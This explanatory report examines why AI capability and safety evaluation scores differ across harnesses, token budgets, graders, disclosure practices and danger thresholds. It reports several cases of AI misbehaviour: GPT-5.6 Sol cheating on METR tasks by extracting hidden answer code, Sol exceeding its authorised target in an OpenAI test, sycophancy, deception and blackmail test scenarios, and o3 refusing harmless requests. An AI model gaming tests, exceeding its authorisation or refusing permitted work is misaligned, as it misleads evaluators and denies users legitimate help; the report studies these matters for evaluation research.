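METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human experts first do most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that item response theory uses, with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them, which is often much less time than people need.

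In contrast to the large harness effects, METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference on this measure when it compared its own general harnesses in February with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5% for GPT-5.

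The results may differ because the harnesses METR tested were all meant to help a model finish long tasks, while ARC Prize deliberately kept its Standard harness minimal. Codex and Claude Code may also have been at a disadvantage, because both are designed for a human user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was present. Preliminary results also hinted that the better of METR's own two harnesses depends on the model, with Opus doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

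The rule for counting successes had a much larger effect in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from its data.

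| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The horizon is so sensitive because it depends on where the model begins to fail. If cheating on the longest tasks counts as success, few failures remain to show where the curve should fall below 50%, and the estimate extends far beyond the length of METR's longest tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

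The rule for counting cheating could also change Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of the published figures for both. Their horizons would rise under that rule too, though Opus's would probably rise less than Sol's, since METR had detected less cheating in earlier public models.

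METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The best rule for scoring exploits depends partly on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count an exploited bug as a failure, while a tester who worries about cyberattacks may learn more from the exploit than from a legitimate solution.

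### Computing budget and number of attempts

Testers can study how a computing budget affects scores without rerunning a model at each limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models unusually large budgets and recorded when each run first succeeded. They measured budgets in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. A run that first succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at any lower limit, so one set of runs gives a score for every budget. All six models used the same harness.

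The gains from a larger token budget varied widely by benchmark. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, added only 0.3 points. The two large gains had spreads of 11.0 and 10.4 points around their averages, so the extra budget did not help every model equally. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it uses only 12 problems.

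Cyber tests show how much the token budget could matter for danger thresholds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. The order stayed the same, but the gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours.

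Most of that growth disappears when measured as a ratio, since one horizon grew sevenfold and the other sixfold. But newer models do gain more in proportion. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked progress at 2.5 million tokens would therefore underestimate both the level of cyber ability and its rate of growth. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in AISI's cyber suite, which takes a person 12 hours.

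AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Two developers testing the same model against the same threshold could then reach opposite conclusions because one stopped its runs earlier.

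Testers must also decide how to divide the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten shorter runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath they added only 2.8 points. Newer models tended to benefit less on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

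Longer runs tend to widen the lead of newer models, while restarts tend to narrow it. This pattern comes from only six models, and the paper doesn't report that it reversed their overall order. But two developers who each used 10 million tokens per task could disagree about how far a new model had advanced if one used longer runs and the other used restarts.

Feedback during a run also affects scores. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, further attempts added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without this feedback. They consider such feedback most realistic where someone can check the answer independently, for example by running code. Testers have more reason to allow it in cyber evaluations, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, than in biology evaluations, where a novice who asks for laboratory advice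 often can't check it straight away.

### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards can change a score more than any of these choices, because a model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of what it knows. If two developers both test with strict safeguards, a strong model and a weak one may both score zero, which hides the difference between them.

Public results rarely isolate the effect of changing the method. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI uses that phrase only for Sol. If Astra was tested with its safeguards on, the 48-point difference combines the effect of the safeguards with any improvement in the model.

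A clean comparison would test one model with its safeguards on and then off. METR could have done this because OpenAI gave it both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, but METR's post doesn't include separate scores for the two.

### The grader

A change of grader can alter a safety score even when every answer stays the same. *MUSE* (2026) used two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, to grade the same 190 answers from attempts to draw out harmful content. The graders agreed on 83.7% of the answers, but GPT-4o counted 12.1% (about 23) as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 counted 4.7% (about 9). In all 14 disagreements over compliance, GPT-4o marked the answer as compliant and GPT-5.2 did not. This consistent difference in strictness made one harmful-compliance rate more than double the other, which the fairly high agreement rate would not reveal.

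Changing the grader can change which model looks safer, as well as the scores themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based grader found that an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put the rates at 64% and 36%. Haiku looked safer under the first grader and much less safe under the second, so the graders differed in more than strictness. These are older models, but a developer that used either grader alone would have had no sign that the ranking depended on the grader.

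A grader's errors can depend on the model that wrote the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic safety graders with human labels on answers from four openly downloadable models. The graders' accuracy varied with the model, the type of attack and the subject. However, people checked only answers that another automatic grader had marked as harmful, so the study measures false alarms better than missed harm.

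A grader's false alarms can distort results more when testers allow many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent. An attack that makes 100 attempts then has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of at least one false success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this kind of repeated sampling inflated the reported success of attacks. A developer that allows more attempts may therefore make its model look less safe only because the grader has more chances to be wrong.

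Graders also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 9 graders on the answers of 39 models. They measured how similar two models were by how often they gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

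Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When questions have more than two options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the questions to calculate how similar each grader was to the models it graded. Each grader then marked the models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This is probably because a grader that shares a model's misconception will accept the model's mistake as correct.

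This bias can reverse the ranking of two models. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. On the free-text version, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, Llama received 67% and Qwen2.5-7B received 71%. The change in format may account for some of the difference. A detailed marking scheme might reduce the bias, since the grader would rely less on its own knowledge.

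A developer that uses its own model to grade a dangerous-capability test may overstate the danger of its own products, because a higher score means more dangerous knowledge. The same grader would tend to understate the danger of a competitor's dissimilar model. Excluding the tested model from the grading doesn't solve this, because Goel and colleagues found the bias across different model families too.

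### Choosing between the scores

Re-testing one model with a different method can show how much the method affects the score, because the model's ability stays the same, but not which score better predicts real danger. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is no more its true score than its 62.7% is. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

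Because an attacker would also look for the best method, it is reasonable to trust the highest score when the extra points come from something an attacker could copy, such as a better harness or a budget of $60 per run. That reasoning doesn't apply when the points come from a lenient grader, or from a tester who tells the model which answers are right. McFadyen and colleagues suggest matching the budget to the attacker, with large budgets for well-resourced groups and small ones for people with little money. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it assumes that the threat model is right.

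Testers need a result from outside the test to find out which method predicts danger better. They could run threat simulations in which novices use several models, and see which method's scores best match how far the novices get. The answer would apply only to that kind of attacker and task. A method that predicts how much a model helps novices in a laboratory may still poorly predict how much the same model could help a skilled hacker.

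## What developers' published reports allow a reader to compare

Two results are comparable only as far as both system cards describe how the developers got them. A reader who doesn't know which harness, token budget or grader each developer used can't allow for the differences. Several groups of researchers have compared the contents of such reports.

### A checklist for reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out six groups of criteria for what a report should state about a test of chemical or biological ability. They revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover tests made up of questions or tasks, but not trials with human novices.

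| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might do what harm with the tested ability, which scores would show that the model has or lacks it, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, where the marking scheme came from, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and attempts |
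| Performance | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored and how testers recruited them, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for future models, how long staff had to study the results, and any disagreements |

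There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has to meet different criteria from a test graded by an AI model. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23.

A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for going further. The criterion on what scores mean requires developers, at minimum, to say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, they must give the score ranges and say whether they chose them before or after running the test. In the paper's invented example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% rules out expert-level laboratory advice, because undergraduates reach 60% on the same questions. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing.

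STREAM rates how fully a developer describes a test, so a bad test with a thorough description can get full marks. It also counts only what is in the report. If the makers of a public test have published human scores and the developer leaves them out, the developer gets no credit, although a reader could look them up. Readers can therefore find out slightly more than a low STREAM score suggests.

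### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most tests separately, noting the passages that supported each judgement. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first pass through the Gemini report, for lack of time. The researchers sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other reasonable readers might score some items differently.

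Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven. These totals overstate how well any single report did, because they use the best result for each criterion across all three. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test and 8 of 22 on another. On their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

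The reports are also harder to compare because they omit different things. All three included a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Anthropic also used a harder answer format than the other two. These differences left readers no sound way to rank the three models on virology.

Comparing a model's scores with human scores can change how readers interpret them. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published studies. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini had.

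The seven criteria that nobody met include giving sample questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, a reader can't tell whether the test measures memory for facts or the ability to plan.

Developers' failure to state what results would change their conclusions matters most for danger thresholds. If two developers get similar scores but only one declares its model dangerous, the other may have a higher threshold or may have given more weight to other evidence. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI sets some internally, but neither explained which combination of results would have changed its overall verdict.

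These findings cover three reports that were among the most detailed of their time, from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Other companies had published too little to assess. Reporting may have improved since, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that it was already becoming more detailed.

### Why developers withhold details

Some omissions are probably deliberate, and the researchers guess at the companies' reasons. A sample question about a pathogen might be hazardous, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. Details of elicitation could help an attacker get more out of the model, and they may be commercially valuable.

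STREAM addresses each concern. Developers can black out a pathogen's name and still show how hard a question is, and publishing one sample question reveals little of the test. If a detail has to stay secret, the developer loses no marks for omitting it, provided they show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

An institute's confirmation that a developer's elicitation was sound helps a reader judge whether that developer tested its model properly, but it helps much less in comparing developers. Suppose one institute confirms that developer A's elicitation was sound and another confirms the same of developer B's, but A allowed 10 million tokens per task and B allowed 50 million. Both statements are true, yet only someone who sees the details of both tests would know that B's model had a large advantage.

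### Which tests developers report

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has published tables covering more companies in less depth. The tables list what eight developers reported for one 2025 model each in four areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and misaligned behaviour such as deception. In 15 of the 32 combinations of developer and area, the tables show no mention of any test. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba account for 12, and Meta and xAI for the other three.

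The cybersecurity entries show how little the tests overlap even among companies that report them.

| Developer and model | Cyber tests listed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CyberGym, Cybench, 23 private capture-the-flag problems, simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Capture-the-flag problems, five simulated networks, an outside assessment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three sets of capture-the-flag problems from undergraduate to professional level, eight challenges on key skills |
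| xAI, Grok 4 | Cybench, a test of cyber knowledge |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests of automated attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, with no named test |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None mentioned |

In cybersecurity, Cybench is the only named test that appears twice. In biology, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used some form of SecureBio's virology test, but xAI used only the questions without images, and Google DeepMind used the single-answer format. For AI research, Anthropic used a hard subset of the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI used 477 of its problems. A reader who matched these scores by test name would be comparing different versions of the tests.

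Summaries of a model card can also differ depending on who makes them. According to the tables, Google DeepMind's biology and chemistry tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro had human and expert baselines, but Reed and colleagues looked for these in the model card and didn't find them. Google may have revised the card between the two readings, or the institute may have used a looser definition of a baseline.

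### Who ran the test, and with what access

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at the circumstances of a test more than its technical details. From 25 earlier papers they derived three principles, that evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. They added six things a report should cover:

- who the evaluators were
- what they evaluated
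- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information on access, such as whether safeguards were off, or on computing budget and time. None of the six company safety policies they read called for this information. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a score came from evaluators who had four days and a model with its safeguards on, or from evaluators who had a month and a model with its safeguards off.

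Detail varied about as much within one company as between companies. Four Google DeepMind documents scored 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44, while two OpenAI system cards both scored 0.89 and Anthropic's scored 0.78. The two Google DeepMind documents on Gemini, its main model, scored higher than the two on Gemma, its smaller open model. A reader who judged a company's openness from one document could easily get it wrong. The three-point scale is also crude, and it measures only disclosure, so a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would get a 2 for review.

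### How often two organisations get the same score

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a database instead of a close reading. In June 2026, the database held 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. The study is more recent than the others and far larger, but few of its benchmarks resemble developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities.

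The database gives each result a comparability signal. It takes all the published scores for one model on one benchmark with one scoring rule, and calculates:

spread = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

The database flags a result if the spread between reported scores is above 0.05. It checks the spread across the different set-ups one organisation used, and again across organisations. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The spread is (98.9 − 84.7) / 100, or 0.142, so the database flags the result.

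Very few results can be checked across organisations, because for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs only one party has published a score. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model by the same rule. They flagged 94 of these, and the other 87 (48%) passed. Those 87 are about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule in the database.

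The paper also includes a more reassuring result, that only 7.2% of model-benchmark pairs reported by several parties showed a gap above the limit. But there are about 900 such pairs and only 181 cases with a shared scoring rule, so most of the pairs that showed no gap probably had no two comparable scores.

The 5% limit is also the same for every test and does not account for chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 40-question test, two independent runs would differ by more than 5 points about 58% of the time, so the signal would often flag a test that both organisations had run identically. It can also miss differences in set-up, because two organisations with different set-ups may get similar scores by chance. Some large gaps may come from errors in the database, which can treat two benchmarks with similar names as one. The result is still discouraging.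 When a second organisation had measured the same model on the same test, its score was within 5 points of the first about half the time, and a gap of 5 points is often larger than the difference between two developers' models.

Readers usually can't find the cause of a gap from the database alone. In 96.5% of the combinations, it lacks at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For tests of AI agents, it never records the limits on the run, although a token budget can determine whether a model succeeds. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers none. Volunteers and automatic tools fill the database, so the original reports may include some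 of the missing settings.

### The wording of danger thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lets readers compare nine companies' verdicts, even when their scores can't be compared, by quoting their danger thresholds side by side. The other three safety policies it covers set no such thresholds. Some of the policies have changed since then.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

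A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, "cyber uplift level 1", if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. That depends on the number of attackers and the quality of defences as well as on the model. The same model could therefore reach the threshold in one year but not in another with fewer attackers, while its status under OpenAI's wording would not change.

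Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in the version METR read. It listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and promised to work out a threshold later.

In biology and chemistry, the companies' thresholds look more alike.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
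| Anthropic | CB-1: concerns known weapons | CB-2: concerns novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None quoted |

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds do not necessarily match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, although both companies separate known threats from new ones. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. A company that used today's search engines and chatbots as the baseline would find a smaller gain from the same model. The Anthropic policy that METR quotes, which predates the CB labels, applied to models that could help people with basic technical training obtain and deploy a weapon. OpenAI's High threshold covers only help with creating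 one. A model that helped with production but not deployment could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's earlier one.

The two companies' higher levels diverged further. Anthropic's older policy based its top level on how much a model helps weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states, including by speeding up existing processes. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that help experts create new threats or that do the laboratory work themselves. A model that made an existing state programme much faster without inventing anything could therefore reach Anthropic's top level but not OpenAI's.

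To judge whether a model can automate AI research, the companies mostly compare it with their own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's lower level, which it has since updated, was set at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. One of Google DeepMind's levels is set at a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The same model could therefore meet a threshold based on junior staff at one company but not at another, if only the first company's junior staff do routine work.

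The level names can also mislead. "Critical" is OpenAI's top level, but it is Amazon's only level. In cybersecurity, Amazon's Critical means helping a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, which is closer to OpenAI's lower level, High. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels".

### Why the labels do not rank models

GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5.5 is at CB-1 but not CB-2, which are levels that concern biology. Because the labels cover different abilities, readers can't use them to tell which model is more dangerous.

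Even if both companies' labels described the same ability, they might not show which model is more able. Suppose the companies' biology thresholds could be placed on one scale, with invented values of 80 for Critical, 40 for CB-1 and 90 for CB-2. A Critical model would be at 80 or above, while a model at CB-1 but not CB-2 could be anywhere from 40 to just under 90. If the Critical model were at 82 and the other at 88, the model with the milder label would be more able. Two labels show which model is more able only if their ranges do not overlap, and nobody has placed the real thresholds on a common scale.

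Labels do not rank even one company's models, because OpenAI's top level, Critical, has no upper limit. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a cheap model that OpenAI rates Critical and suggests for jobs such as copying invoices into accounting software. OpenAI recommends other models for the hardest programming. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a specialist model with the same rating. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The shared label would not help a government decide which of the two models to examine first.

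OpenAI's cyber thresholds also omit the price of an attack. Terra costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker who got past Terra's safeguards could buy ten times as many tokens for the same money. Some companies do include cost, such as Meta, whose cyber thresholds depend on whether a model can do the work for much less than criminals charge for it, or in a short time.

A label also depends on how sure the developer must be before applying it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* stated that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI ran more tests, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold. A developer that applied the label as soon as it could not rule out such abilities would have done so more than three weeks earlier, while one that waited for proof might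 have done so later or not at all.

The definitions behind the labels may soon change. Astra's rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, Help Net Security still used the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Before comparing an OpenAI label with anything, even an earlier OpenAI label, a reader has to check which document and version it comes from.

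The label also does not determine what the company does with a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review at each stage, from training to use inside the company to public release. The reviews also cover evidence of how the model tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. A release shows that OpenAI judged the combination of ability, behavior and safeguards acceptable, so it is poor evidence about ability alone.

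OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy in which companies would agree on capability limits based on perplexity and other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four on average, its perplexity is 4, and a better model has a lower value. The limits would mean the same thing at every company if all of them calculated perplexity in the same way, but the value depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the values for its own models, but they come from its internal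 code and outsiders cannot check them.

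## Tests run by one party on several developers' models

A single organisation can avoid some of these differences by running the same test on several developers' models. This keeps the test and the grader the same, but the method can still work better on some models than on others. For example, the tester may have better access to one company's models, or may know more about how to get them to perform well.

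### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a companion report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's. Most of the tests were propensity evaluations.

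The exchange covered six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company tested its own models as well as the other's, so each set of tests allows a comparison between the two companies' models. Both companies switched off some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

In Anthropic's main test, one AI model questioned another. The test used 250 seed prompts, each describing a situation. In one, a partner at a wealth management firm asks for investment advice, and the firm's files contain orders to move clients into risky products with high fees. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user, invented the files and tools, and talked to the model under test. Anthropic pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 from each side, with 250 longer ones of 80 turns. Claude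 Opus 4 then scored the conversations for traits such as cooperation with misuse. It wasn't told which model it was scoring, though in rare cases the model gave its own name.

On most measures, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. However, o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores are not meaningful in absolute terms, because they depend on which situations the "fairly arbitrary" seed prompts covered. They put more trust in clear differences between models.

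OpenAI mostly used tests that it already ran on its own models.

| What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|
| Keep a password in its instructions secret from the user | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Keep to its original instructions while a user pushes against them | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3 |
| Refuse 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly behind |
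| Answer factual questions without looking anything up, or decline | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time, while o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Work through 13 scenarios that tempt it to deceive, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates, with almost no difference between the companies |

Several of these results don't produce a clear ranking, even though one party ran the same test on every model. The password test was too easy to separate the three models with perfect scores. On the factual questions, the ranking depends on how refusals are weighed against wrong answers. In an invented example, one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first model makes 35 fewer errors but also gives 35 fewer correct answers, and both are right half the time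 when they answer. OpenAI found roughly this pattern on one of its two factual tests, where o3 and the Claude models had similar ratios of right to wrong answers.

A model that deceived in every run of one deception scenario and never in the other 12 would have the same average rate, 7.7%, as a model that deceived in 7.7% of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's deception rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

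The results on forbidden requests show that using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The automatic grader tended to miss refusals that politely redirected the user instead of bluntly saying no, and it erred more often on Claude's answers.

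The scoring rule magnified the effect of such errors because it counted only the most harmful tenth of the answers. Sixty requests in 20 versions each give 1,200 answers, so the worst tenth is 120. Suppose a model refused all 1,200 requests, but the grader wrongly marked 60 answers (5%) as completely harmful. Those 60 would make up half of the worst tenth, and the model's score would fall from 1 to 0.5.

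### Tests built around a developer's own models

Both companies had designed many of their tests around the weaknesses of their own models. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Claude. It also developed nearly all of the deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had Claude's known problems in mind when it built a set of scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or leak documents.

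Testing two companies' models on prompts chosen because one company's model failed on them makes the other company's models look safer. Suppose models P and Q each fail on 10% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If P's developer keeps only the prompts P failed on, then P fails on all of them and Q still fails on 10%. Q appears ten times safer even though the two models are equally safe. The bias is smaller if the models share weaknesses, or if P's developer has since fixed some of the failures.

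OpenAI said it expected Claude's lead on conflicting instructions for this reason. The same bias makes the near tie on deception less reassuring for Anthropic, because Claude might have done worse than OpenAI's models on scenarios that weren't built against either company's models. But the bias can't explain all the results, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly in Anthropic's tests despite any advantage it gave them.

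### What happens when testers don't know the model

Anthropic ran its main test in a harness it had built and optimised for Claude. The harness put tool commands in the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's own system for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, the model wrote that it would use a tool and then ended its turn without doing so. Anthropic thinks the harness almost certainly caused this.

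The harness also didn't keep the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. This could have put o3 and o4-mini at a particular disadvantage, since they reason before every answer. ARC Prize later found with its puzzle games that keeping this reasoning can matter a lot. Bowman and colleagues don't think these problems substantially changed the results on misuse or sycophancy, which depend less on tools.

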